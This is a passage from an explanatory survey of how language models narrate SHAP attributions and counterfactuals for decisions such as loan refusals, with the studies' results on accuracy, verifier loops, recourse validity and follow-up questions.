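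Retrieval adds background documents to the prompt. *NEURON*, published in May 2026, does this for predictions of whether a heart-failure patient in intensive care will die in hospital. It retrieves the patient's clinical notes, entries from a standard medical vocabulary, and a curated list of danger thresholds for the model's 18 clinical inputs. Ordinary code puts these passages in the prompt, along with the main SHAP values and their directions. The narrator, Qwen2.5 14B, covers each kind of evidence in its own section and combines them in a final section.

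The researchers generated the narration 30 times from the same inputs, and an LLM judge, gpt-oss 20B, scored the results from 0 to 1. The narrations scored 0.85 for plausibility and 0.82 for usefulness, compared with 0.71 and 0.50 for the SHAP output converted to text. The faithfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.75. By an automatic count, the narrations gave the correct name, value and direction for 72% of the required features. That figure may be too low, because the count used slightly different SHAP values from those given to the narrator.

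NEURON's narrator added outside information despite explicit rules against it. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving the drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed that the patient was not. The researchers have not yet tested the system with clinicians.

The added documents can also lead a narration to mix statements about the model with statements about the case. NEURON's sample narration attributes a patient's low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs, and its prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or attributions, so a doctor reading the final section can't tell which statements describe the model and which describe the patient.

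### Checking and rewriting

Another approach is to let the narrator write freely and then return its errors for correction. He and Martens tested this on 100 drafts, 20 each about students, football awards, credit applicants, diabetes and strokes. The drafts could go through up to two revisions, and the system had up to four roles:

- The *narrator* rewrites the text.
- The *evaluator* extracts the ranks, directions and values, and code compares them with the SHAP table. Its feedback names the feature and the type of error, but not the right answer.
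- The *critic* supplies the right answer and explains how to correct the text. In one version it is ordinary code, and in the other a language model condenses the code's instructions.
- The *coherence agent* suggests edits that would make the text flow better, without seeing the SHAP table.

In each run, one language model filled every role that needed one. He and Martens repeated the experiment with five models and five combinations of roles. They also tried using a majority vote among all five models as the evaluator. The table shows how many of 100 narrations the evaluator still flagged after the last revision, with the voting results in brackets.

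| Model | Evaluator only | With language-model critic | With code critic | With language-model critic and coherence agent | With code critic and coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (1) | 9 (6) | 8 (6) | 28 (23) | 25 (20) |
| GPT-5 | 6 (4) | 9 (7) | 10 (8) | 25 (17) | 24 (14) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 (15) | 5 (9) | 7 (7) | 21 (23) | 24 (32) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 (7) | 8 (3) | 5 (8) | 47 (40) | 41 (39) |
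| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 (15) | 13 (7) | 12 (8) | 28 (26) | 35 (27) |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the simplest design cut the number of flagged narrations from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The designs with a critic did less well, but the difference is smaller than the counts suggest. He and Martens read the remaining flagged texts and found that many were arguably correct but ambiguously worded. The critic's instructions focused on moving sentences and discouraged other changes. The simplest design didn't have these instructions, so Claude was free to word the ranking more clearly.

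DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama benefited from the critic. Without it, 14 of DeepSeek's narrations remained flagged, 10 of them because the feedback hadn't given the right answer. Revision could also correct errors that came from a narrator's general assumptions. One draft had described a lack of family support as bad for a student's chances, although the SHAP value for that feature was favourable. He and Martens report that revision with Claude largely resolved such errors.

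The coherence agent undid much of the benefit. With Claude and the language-model critic, adding the agent lowered rank accuracy from 0.905 to 0.860, although sign and value accuracy rose. The agent sometimes suggested grouping the favourable features together, which reads well but breaks the order of importance. Other suggestions were sound, such as deleting "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential feature. The procedure may also have contributed to the drop in rank accuracy, because with the agent every narration went through both revisions, even if it was correct from the start. Without the agent, a narration left the loop as soon as it passed the check.

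Voting usually reduced the number of flags, but with DeepSeek it increased them in four of the five designs. DeepSeek was the best model at extracting claims from difficult texts, so the others could outvote it when it was right. The vote both guided the revisions and produced the final score, so a lower number of flags may partly reflect fewer false alarms instead of better texts.

More revisions brought little further improvement. After nine revisions with the code critic, the five models had 27 flagged narrations in total, and He and Martens attributed 23 of these to extraction mistakes. Longer explanations were harder to repair. Final rank accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 with eight features, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 with four.

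### Using a second model as verifier

The two-stage framework that Mermigkis and colleagues published in April 2026 uses a verifier to judge each narration's faithfulness, coherence and completeness and to look for invented content. If the verifier rejects the text, it sends its reasons back to the narrator. People labelled both the accepted and the rejected texts, so this study provides better evidence than He and Martens's results, which can't show how many errors the evaluator missed.

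The best narrator, gpt-oss 20B, wrote 940 texts, of which 209 contained errors. The results depended heavily on the verifier.

| Verifier | Faulty texts rejected | Faulty texts accepted | Correct texts rejected | Faulty share of accepted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 209 | 0 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 182 | 27 | 18 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9 | 200 | 23 | 22.0% |

Qwen3 removed most of the errors, rejecting 182 faulty texts and 18 correct ones. The paper's text gives the number of blocked errors as 164, but that is the difference between these two counts. DeepSeek-R1 was almost useless and rejected more correct texts than faulty ones.

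A verifier that works well with one narrator may be less reliable with another. As the verifier, Qwen3 missed 13% of the faulty texts by gpt-oss but 22% of those by DeepSeek-R1. Tests that use deliberately inserted errors can hide this weakness, as Qwen3 achieved 100% accuracy on such texts.

The researchers tested the repair step on 65 faulty texts, allowing up to ten revisions of each. The verifier accepted 63 or 64 of them, depending on the pair of models. The paper treats this as evidence of strong correction, but its measure of correctness was the verifier's own acceptance, and it reports no human labels for the revised texts. The process takes about three minutes per narration but improves readability, with gpt-oss's texts at about a grade 13 reading level, compared with grade 22 for the raw explanations.

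### How a loop can hide errors

A loop that runs until its own checker is satisfied gives each faulty text several chances to slip through. Suppose the checker misses a share *m* of faulty texts, and each revision corrects a share *r* of the texts it rejects. The share of initially faulty texts that the loop eventually releases with an error is then

$$\frac{m}{1-(1-m)(1-r)}$$

Qwen3 missed 27 of gpt-oss's 209 faulty texts, so the miss rate *m* is about 0.13. If each revision corrected half of the rejected texts, and Qwen3 missed errors in the revised texts at the same rate, the loop would release about 48 faulty texts, all approved by Qwen3. Discarding the rejected texts instead of revising them would release only 27.

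The problem is worse when the narrator and the checker are prone to the same errors. Mermigkis and colleagues used different models for the two roles to reduce this risk, but models trained on similar texts can still learn the same assumptions.

An independent test can reveal errors missed by both the model that writes a narration and the model that checks it. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, uses language models to write stories based on causal diagrams and to check those stories. Because both steps depend on language models, it adds a separate exam that includes reconstructing the diagram from the story. A bank could have people label a random sample of approved narrations.

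Any later edit also needs a new check, even one that only shortens an approved narration. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) similarly points out that when a language model puts a solver's proven result into words, the proof covers the formula but not the model's wording. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) warns that shortening a passage can remove facts. In its system, a language model can edit text, but ordinary code decides whether to accept each edit.

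### Falling back to a template or chart

Some narrations will still fail after the last permitted revision. CausalDS discards such stories, as it did with 5 of the 749 in its first batch, but a bank still has to give the applicant an explanation. Pratama and Tseng recommend showing a fixed template whenever a narration fails their audit, as phi-2's narrations did. *Less Is More* (2026) describes the same design in a mobile word game, where templates supply the hints whenever the language model fails. A SHAP chart could also serve as the fallback, but the reader would have to interpret the numbers.

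The fallback only helps when the checker detects an error, so the number of revisions still matters. In He and Martens's simplest design with Claude, falling back immediately would have replaced 30 of the 100 narrations with templates. Allowing one revision would have reduced this to 6, and allowing two would have reduced it to 3. The second revision keeps only three more narrations from being replaced and creates another chance for errors in the remaining faulty texts to go undetected, so one revision may be the better limit.

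Templates would probably appear most often in unusual cases, because narrators are more likely to reverse the direction of a feature's effect when that direction is surprising. Applicants with the most surprising explanations would then receive the plainest text. The bank could avoid this difference by giving every applicant the template sentences and adding the narration only when it passes the check. The NEURON paper similarly recommends using narrations alongside SHAP output rather than in place of it.

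## What goes wrong when a counterfactual is turned into advice?

A counterfactual is a changed application that the model would approve, so it shows the refused applicant how much smaller the loan would have to be. A SHAP table shows only that the loan amount counted most. Narrators often rewrite the counterfactual as advice, such as "apply for a smaller loan". This adds a prediction that was not in the counterfactual about what will happen if the applicant acts.

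### How a program finds a counterfactual

Suppose the bank refuses every application with a predicted risk of 0.5 or more. The applicant's risk is 0.61, so the program needs a similar application that scores below 0.5. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

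Here *x* is the original application, *x′* is the changed one and *y′* is the output the search is aiming for. The first term penalises a prediction that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original. The program increases λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. As a sensible first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

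MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature *k* usually varies between people. Dividing by it puts money and years on a common scale. Summing absolute differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that are easier to explain because they change only a few features.

For the bank's applicants, suppose the MAD is 4,000 for the loan amount and 2 years for credit history.

| Application | Predicted risk | Decision | Distance |
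|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 30,000, 2 years | 0.61 | Refused | 0 |
| 24,000, 2 years | 0.54 | Refused | 1.5 |
| 30,000, 3 years | 0.55 | Refused | 0.5 |
| 24,000, 3 years | 0.48 | Approved | 2.0 |
| 30,000, 7 years | 0.49 | Approved | 2.5 |
| 18,000, 2 years | 0.49 | Approved | 3.0 |

The closest of the three approved applications combines a smaller loan with a longer history. But an applicant who needs the money soon might prefer to borrow only 18,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on something the person can't change.

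DiCE, a method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for a whole set at once. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective for *k* counterfactuals as

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

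The first two terms again penalise wrong predictions and distance. The last term favours counterfactuals that differ from one another, and the λ values set the balance between the terms. For the bank's applicant, DiCE could return all three approved applications in the table.

### Why a different decision is not yet a recommendation

A counterfactual can explain a decision, or give someone grounds to contest it, even if nobody could act on it. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades and found counterfactuals that changed Black students' race. These counterfactuals are useless as advice, but they are evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. If a developer excludes changes to race from the search for counterfactuals, the advice becomes more sensible but that evidence is lost, so an auditor and an applicant may need different searches.

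*Algorithmic recourse* is a change that a person could make to reverse a decision. Methods for finding it usually begin with a list of features that must stay fixed. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, fixes sex and age in its income data but lets the socioeconomic features change. A general list can't fit everyone because, as *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out, what someone can realistically change depends on their circumstances. For example, one applicant could manage with 24,000, while another may need the full 30,000 to buy a van for work.

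Changing one feature can also change others. According to *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025), counterfactual methods tend to treat features as independent, so they might advise an overweight young patient to lower their diabetes risk by exercising less. For the bank's applicant, a counterfactual might replace renting with living with relatives and leave the income at 48,000. If the relatives live in a town with lower wages, the applicant's next application will also show a lower income, a combination the model has never evaluated.

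Karimi and colleagues (2021) address this by searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest input that changes the outcome. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature responds to the others, to work out what else an action would change. Tabei (2026) explains in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* that such methods typically need at least a known causal graph, a map of which features affect which others, and that this graph is often unavailable.

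Advice can also become outdated before the applicant finishes following it. The applicant needs a year to turn a 2-year credit history into a 3-year one, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. Recourse methods generally assume that the model stays fixed, but *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) is part of a line of research on keeping advice valid after updates.

The advice can even stop working because applicants follow it. Suppose many refused applicants cut their request to 24,000 and borrow the other 6,000 elsewhere. They are no more likely to repay, so the bank's next model rates loans of 24,000 as riskier than the current model does, and the bank refuses later applicants who follow the same advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore advises institutions to recommend only actions that can improve the applicant's actual qualification,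 and warns against relying on standard counterfactuals for advice.

### How the wording can make advice fail

A careful narration of the closest counterfactual could read:

> The model would have approved an application for 24,000 with a credit history of 3 years, if everything else had stayed the same. Neither change alone would have been enough.

A less careful narrator might write:

> To get approved, reduce your loan to 24,000 or build up a 3-year credit history.

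Both numbers are right and both changes go in the right direction, so a check that compares only features and values would pass this text. But an applicant who asks for 24,000 tomorrow has a predicted risk of 0.54 and is refused again, and one who waits a year and asks for 30,000 has a predicted risk of 0.55 and is also refused.

Other small changes in wording can do similar damage.

| Distortion | The narrator writes | The bank's model |
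|---|---|---|
| "Or" for "and" | "24,000 or a 3-year history" | Refuses both options (0.54 and 0.55) |
| Dropped condition | "Apply for 24,000" | Refuses (0.54) |
| Rounded threshold | "About 25,000, with a 3-year history" | Refuses, if its output jumps to 0.51 just above 24,000 |
| Promise | "You will be approved next year" | Approves today's version (0.48), which says nothing about next year's model |
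| Added tip | "Paying off your credit cards will also help" | Has no feature for credit card debt |

When a counterfactual changes two features together, an LLM can wrongly present each change as enough on its own. This happens in the worked example in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (Fredes and Vitrià, 2024). A model had predicted that a married man in a blue-collar job earned less than $50,000 a year, and DiCE produced five counterfactuals. One of them made him both divorced and a professional. GPT-4o turned this into two rules, stating that divorce could raise his predicted income if he kept the same occupation, and that a professional job could do so if he stayed married. None of the five counterfactuals contained either change without the other.

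A checking step failed to catch the mistake. GPT-4o wrote a program to count how many counterfactuals contained each change, and the count was one for divorce and one for the professional job. Both counts were correct, but they couldn't show that the two changes came from the same counterfactual. The final advice repeated the claim about divorce, although it added that changing marital status was not a practical recommendation. Another of the five counterfactuals changed the man's gender, which GPT-4o's rules didn't mention.

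### How accurately do language models narrate counterfactuals?

Fredes and Vitrià tested their system on 100 people from the same income data. After GPT-4o wrote an explanation, they gave it the person's details and the explanation, but not the counterfactuals, and asked it to construct an example that the classifier would place in the higher income group. The classifier placed 72% to 93% of the examples in that group, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals. The rate was highest with five counterfactuals and a simple prompt, and lowest with a more elaborate method that merged three explanations.

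Even 93% is weak evidence that the advice works. In the worked example, GPT-4o gave the man a degree, a professional job and self-employment together, although the explanation had presented them as separate steps. The new example passed, but a reader who took only one of the steps might not succeed. GPT-4o could also have constructed a well-paid person from general knowledge, and the experiment did not include a comparison where GPT-4o had no explanation.

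Other systems have been tested on whether the language model reports the counterfactual correctly. In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, one small model writes three drafts and another merges them. After training on a larger model's output, the best pair reported every original and changed value correctly in 99.5% of cases from the income data, but the best result on the Titanic passenger data was about 79%. The larger model scored 86.5% and 59% on the same datasets. These figures cover only the list of values, so they would not reveal an "or" in the text. One draft about income gave the person's age as a reason, although it hadn't changed, and the merging model removed the error.

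Accuracy is lower when the input is a network. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024) used models that predict a scientific paper's subject from its words and citation links. A counterfactual changed some of the words or removed some of the links. The largest narrator (14 billion parameters) named the new subject correctly in 62% to 87% of cases. It correctly listed all the paper's words after the change in 35% to 58% of cases, and all its linked papers in 50% to 76%. The smallest narrator (0.5 billion parameters) scored zero on every measure.

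A counterfactual can also be too long to report in full. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) studies a film recommender. Each counterfactual is a list of films in someone's viewing history, and deleting the whole list pushes the top recommendation out of the top five. The lists averaged 10 to 21 films, depending on the counterfactual method, so a language model condensed each into a phrase such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s".

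Without special training, three small language models wrote phrases that matched only 29% to 43% of the films on the lists. The phrases scored 0.62 to 0.91 out of 1 for language quality. Training on preferred examples raised the match to between 32% and 52%. One phrase, about comedies from the 1980s and 1990s, had a perfect language score but described the films the counterfactual kept better than the ones it deleted. The study did not test whether deleting the films described by a phrase would change the recommendation.

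### Why a true reason can still be bad advice

The most direct evidence on whether advice works comes from written rules, not trained models. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) turned seven sets of rules into programs, including US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that the assets were over the limit but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

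Call a set of facts a *reason* if it is enough for a refusal by itself and would not be enough with any fact removed. If *C* is the set of changeable facts that an explanation cites, then changing them can reverse the decision only if

$$C\cap R\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every reason } R$$

The explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. The family has two reasons with no fact in common, so citing just one of them, even correctly, can't be enough. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough.

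Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, 92% to 99% of explanations from the five strongest commercial models tested were recourse-valid, compared with 23% to 70% from open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. When a refusal had four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Most of the open models improved considerably when asked for every rule that caused the refusal, and the 14 with the most room to improve gained between 14 and 61 percentage points.

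This measure is lenient because it allows any change to the cited facts, even one not suggested in the explanation. Arunkumar V therefore also extracted the exact changes proposed in the explanations and reran the rules. The main comparison used three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Information in the prompt | Recourse-valid | Advice works as written |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, and a request to say what must change | 25–34% | 17–21% |
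| The smallest change that reverses the decision | 58–90% | 30–69% |

The second row is closest to narration because these models had a correct counterfactual in their prompt. They still failed to turn it into working advice in roughly a third to two-thirds of cases. Some of these failures may be extraction mistakes, since nobody checked the extracted changes by hand. Larger models might also do much better, as they did on recourse validity.

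In a separate test, 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote explanations to the person who had been refused, without being given a counterfactual. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases. The prompt asked for an explanation rather than advice, so some of the texts may not have proposed a complete solution.

An ordinary accuracy review would miss most of these failures. When three language models judged whether the explanations' reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two marks. Arunkumar V calculated how often a recourse-valid explanation received a higher mark than an invalid one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but Qwen3.8 27B scored only 0.67. A strong enough judge can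 answer that question usefully, and Arunkumar V found out which judges could by running the rules.

### Running the model on the advice

The bank owns its prediction model, so it can test advice directly before sending it:

1. An extraction model turns the text into a list of changes, keeping every "and" and "or".
2. A program applies the changes to the applicant's data and leaves everything else alone.
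3. The prediction model scores the new application, and the program compares the score with the threshold.

The program has to test each side of an "or" separately, and it has to test any range at its least favourable value, so it tests "a loan of up to 25,000" at 25,000. The faulty advice to the bank's applicant fails, with scores of 0.54 and 0.55. Vague advice, such as "consider a somewhat smaller loan", gives the program no specific input to test, so the bank should send it back and ask for a specific amount.

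Even if a language model helps to find the changes, the prediction model should determine whether they reverse the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that language models asked for the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions generally suggest changes too small to do so. Tabei's system allows for many failed suggestions. A language model proposes several changes at a time, a program rejects any that break the constraints, and the prediction model scores the rest. Only changes that reverse the decision count as counterfactuals. On four datasets, the system found more counterfactuals than DiCE, though DiCE changed fewer features and was faster.

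Other safeguards can't replace this test. Bhattacharya and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build a chatbot that gives advice on lowering the risk of heart disease. They recommend correcting illogical suggestions with fixed rules, then using a language model to judge whether the advice is practical. Both steps could remove bad advice, but a corrected suggestion is a new input, and judging its practicality doesn't show whether it would still lower the predicted risk. Readers can't tell either. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) asked 206 people to rate counterfactuals for trust, which measured whether they believed that a change would work.

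If the advice passes the test, the bank knows that its current model would approve an otherwise identical applicant. The test can't show whether the applicant is able to make the change, what else would change as a result, or whether a smaller loan would make repayment more likely. The approval may even depend on a quirk of the model. Tabei notes that searching for the closest counterfactual can produce the same kind of meaningless edit that researchers use to fool image classifiers. The model has no input for credit cards or budgeting, so tips about them remain untested, and the bank should remove these tips or label them as general advice.

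A narration can reflect these limits without becoming much longer:

> If you had applied today for 24,000 with a 3-year credit history, the model would have predicted a 48% risk, which is below the bank's limit of 50%. You would have needed both changes. The result could differ if your circumstances or the model change before you apply again.

Some people can't reasonably make any change that would get them approved. In the benefit programs that Arunkumar V studied, facts that applicants can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the possible cases with several reasons for refusal. These are shares of the combinations that the rules allow, not of real applicants. The study did not measure whether language models tell such people that nothing they do would help, or suggest something to try anyway.

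## What happens when a follow-up question goes beyond the explanation?

An applicant who reads that the loan amount raised the predicted risk most will probably ask whether the bank would have approved a smaller loan. The SHAP table doesn't contain the answer, but a narrator in a chat window can always write a reply. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 23 of 26 practitioners said that a system for discussing explanations should support follow-up questions. Seventeen wanted the system to decide which explanation method to run, so it has to recognise when a question requires running one.

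### What an answer needs

Follow-up questions differ in where an honest answer would have to come from.

| The answer needs | The applicant asks |
|---|---|
| The same SHAP table | "Did my income count against me?" |
| A new computation on the model | "What if I borrowed 24,000?" |
| Facts about the training data, the model's track record or the bank's policy | "How often is the model wrong about renters?" |
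| A judgement | "Is it fair to count renting against me?" |

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled the best-known collection of such questions in *Questioning the AI*. They listed questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then asked 20 designers at IBM what the users of their products wanted to know. Their question bank has nine categories: why, why not, what if, how to get a different prediction, how to keep the current one, how the model works overall, and its training data, output and performance. They match a feature attribution for a single prediction to only one of the nine, "why". The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 46 of them fitted none of the categories. One designer complained that LIME attributed a prediction of poor sales to a garment's boot cut but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction.

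Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, measured how often people ask each kind of question. They built a chatbot about a model that predicts who would have survived the Titanic, and analysed 621 conversations. Users asked "why" questions in 73 of them, "what if" questions in 72, and questions about the data in 54. They asked about the importance of features in 31 and how to improve their chances in 24. If each type counts once per conversation, and the one question that the chatbot itself suggested is left out, "why" and feature importance questions make up 104 of 311, or about a third. The SHAP table could answer fewer than that, because some users asked which features mattered across all passengers.

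In two smaller collections, people also asked questions that went beyond the explanation. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, gathered 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a planned tool for predicting patients' risks. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, but six also asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about the model's performance. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people used a chatbot to discuss feature attributions for images and asked it 358 questions. Of these, 87 concerned general concepts and 103 asked for such things as further explanations or comparisons between methods, so more than half went beyond the explanation on the screen.

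None of these studies observed people whom a model had just turned down, and the Titanic users came mostly from the data science community. A rejected applicant may care less about how the model works and more about who can change the decision. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, watched 12 art historians use an image search system and found 11 questions missing from the question bank, including who is responsible for the system and whether it learns from the user's activity.

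Some questions seem to be about the table but go beyond it. Users asked about race, nationality and income, which the Titanic model didn't use. A narrator can correctly reply that race is not an input, but it can't conclude that race made no difference, because another feature may partly stand in for it, as Kuźba and Biecek note that ticket class and fare do for income.

### Why a SHAP table can't answer "what if I borrowed less?"

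Suppose the bank uses a simpler model whose only input is the loan amount, and applicants ask for 10,000, 20,000, 25,000 or 30,000 equally often. The table gives the predicted risks from two possible models.

| Loan | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average risk | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SHAP value at 30,000 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

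With a single feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average. For an applicant who wants 30,000, both models give the same prediction, average and SHAP value, so the narrator would receive the same prompt. But at 25,000 the risk falls to zero in model A and stays at 0.6 in model B. If the bank refuses anyone with a risk of 0.5 or above, it would approve the smaller loan under model A but refuse it under model B, so any definite answer the narrator gives about that loan is wrong for at least one of the models.

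The problem remains even if a narrator reasonably assumes that larger loans are never safer, which rules out model A as a strange way to judge loans. A third model, C, could give risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which also average 0.3 and produce a SHAP value of +0.3 at 30,000. The risk never falls as the loan grows in either B or C, yet the bank would approve a loan of 25,000 under C and refuse it under B.

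Scaling the SHAP value doesn't work either. The applicant is asking for 8,750 more than the average loan of 21,250, and this adds 0.3 to the risk. Dividing the 0.3 by the 8,750 gives about 0.034 per thousand, so a loan of 25,000 would have a risk of 0.43. This calculation is exact for a linear model, but the true answers for the three models here are 0, 0.6 and 0.3. Ragodos and colleagues recommend the same division to bring SHAP values closer to the real relationships in the data, though they warn that it doesn't remove the mismatch.

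### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends far beyond small examples. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its values add up the way SHAP values do. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its own effect were the whole model. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have these properties.

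The theorems also need two assumptions:

- **The data.** The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and some of the cases used for comparison lie outside the range that the question is about. If the question concerns loans between 25,000 and 35,000, some applicants must have asked for other amounts.
- **The model.** The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

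Under these assumptions, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. As with models A and B, the proof fixes the predictions near the applicant and adjusts those further away until the attribution reaches the required value. Changing the risk at 25,000 from 0.6 to 0 lowers the average by 0.15. Raising the risks at 10,000 and 20,000 by 0.3 each restores the average, so the SHAP value at 30,000 does not change.

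The main theorem follows from this. Suppose a rule uses only the attributions to decide whether a slightly smaller loan would lower the risk or raise it. Its *specificity* is its lowest chance of being right across all the models in which the risk falls, and its *sensitivity* is its lowest chance of being right across all those in which the risk rises. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

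A coin flip is right half the time for both kinds of model, and no rule can guarantee better than that for both. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model of one kind, it is right at most 10% of the time for some model of the other kind. The same limit applies to a more capable narrator, because the attributions don't contain the missing information.

This result describes the worst case. A narrator can use background knowledge of lending to infer which models are likely, and its answers may often be right, but they then depend on assumptions about lending rather than on the table. Knowing the model's structure also helps. For example, the attributions for a linear model do reveal the effect of a change.

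Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. They took models of the form *f(x) = axⁿ − x*, drew *a* at random from a bell curve and examined the input *x* = 1. For a range of baselines, the attribution and the model's slope had opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether each feature's attribution could show if raising or lowering the feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the model's output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but they also failed in many cases, and nothing indicated in advance which ones.

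SHAP values compare an applicant with the average and were never meant to predict the effect of a small change, so it is unfair to fault SHAP for failing to predict it. The same limit is a good reason for a narrator not to use SHAP values to answer "what if" questions.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to run the model repeatedly. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a feature has any effect close to the applicant's value. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* random queries will detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ with probability

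$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For *L* = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together, to about 20,000 for ten features. But "What if I borrowed 24,000?" is about a single input, so the bank needs to run its model only once.

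### What narrators do when asked anyway

Language models don't reliably stay within the evidence when told to. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, gave a model this instruction, but it sometimes relied on default assumptions about SHAP charts and added assumptions to counterfactuals. Narrators also answer when they have no source explanation, as some did in the electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues.

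The closest evidence on "what if" questions comes from Arunkumar V's study of benefit rules. Three open models had the complete rules in their prompts, but the advice they gave usually failed. A narrator with a SHAP table has less information about the decision than those models had, although a credit decision with a single reason for refusal may be easier to guess.

Language models also make mistakes about the explanation method itself. *Conversational Explanations* used a model to generate practice dialogues and a detector to remove false statements. In one rejected exchange, the model said that Grad-CAM, a method that produces heatmaps over images, had no limitations. Three people later checked 60 answers from the conversations with participants. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, was factually correct in 77% of judgements on questions about the explanation shown and in 70% on questions that went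 further. A version trained on the filtered dialogues scored 87% and 80%. Each percentage is based on ten answers, so the gaps could easily be chance. Many of the questions that went further were about explanation methods in general, and a language model can answer those questions correctly without running anything.

A reader is unlikely to notice when the source of the answers changes. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a travel assistant that recommends a destination and, when asked why, cites preferences the user mentioned earlier. The user can't tell whether those preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards. The paper argues this point and does not test it experimentally. The same problem arises with loans if the narrator takes its first answer from the SHAP table and its second from general knowledge,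 because both appear in the same chat window and in the same confident tone.

### Compute, decline or label

A designer can choose between three responses to a question that the table can't answer. For the bank's original model, with its four features, they might look like this:

| Response | Reply to "What if I borrowed 24,000?" |
|---|---|
| Run a new computation | "For a loan of 24,000, with everything else unchanged, the model predicts a 54% risk. The limit is 50%, so the bank would still refuse." |
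| Decline and say why | "The explanation compares your application with the average. It does not show what the model would predict for a different loan." |
| Use general knowledge with a label | "Lenders usually see smaller loans as less risky. This is general information, and I have not checked it against the bank's model." |

The labelled answer is true but not very useful, because the applicant could take it as encouragement, apply for 24,000 and be refused again. When one run of the model would settle the question, running it is better than labelling the answer.

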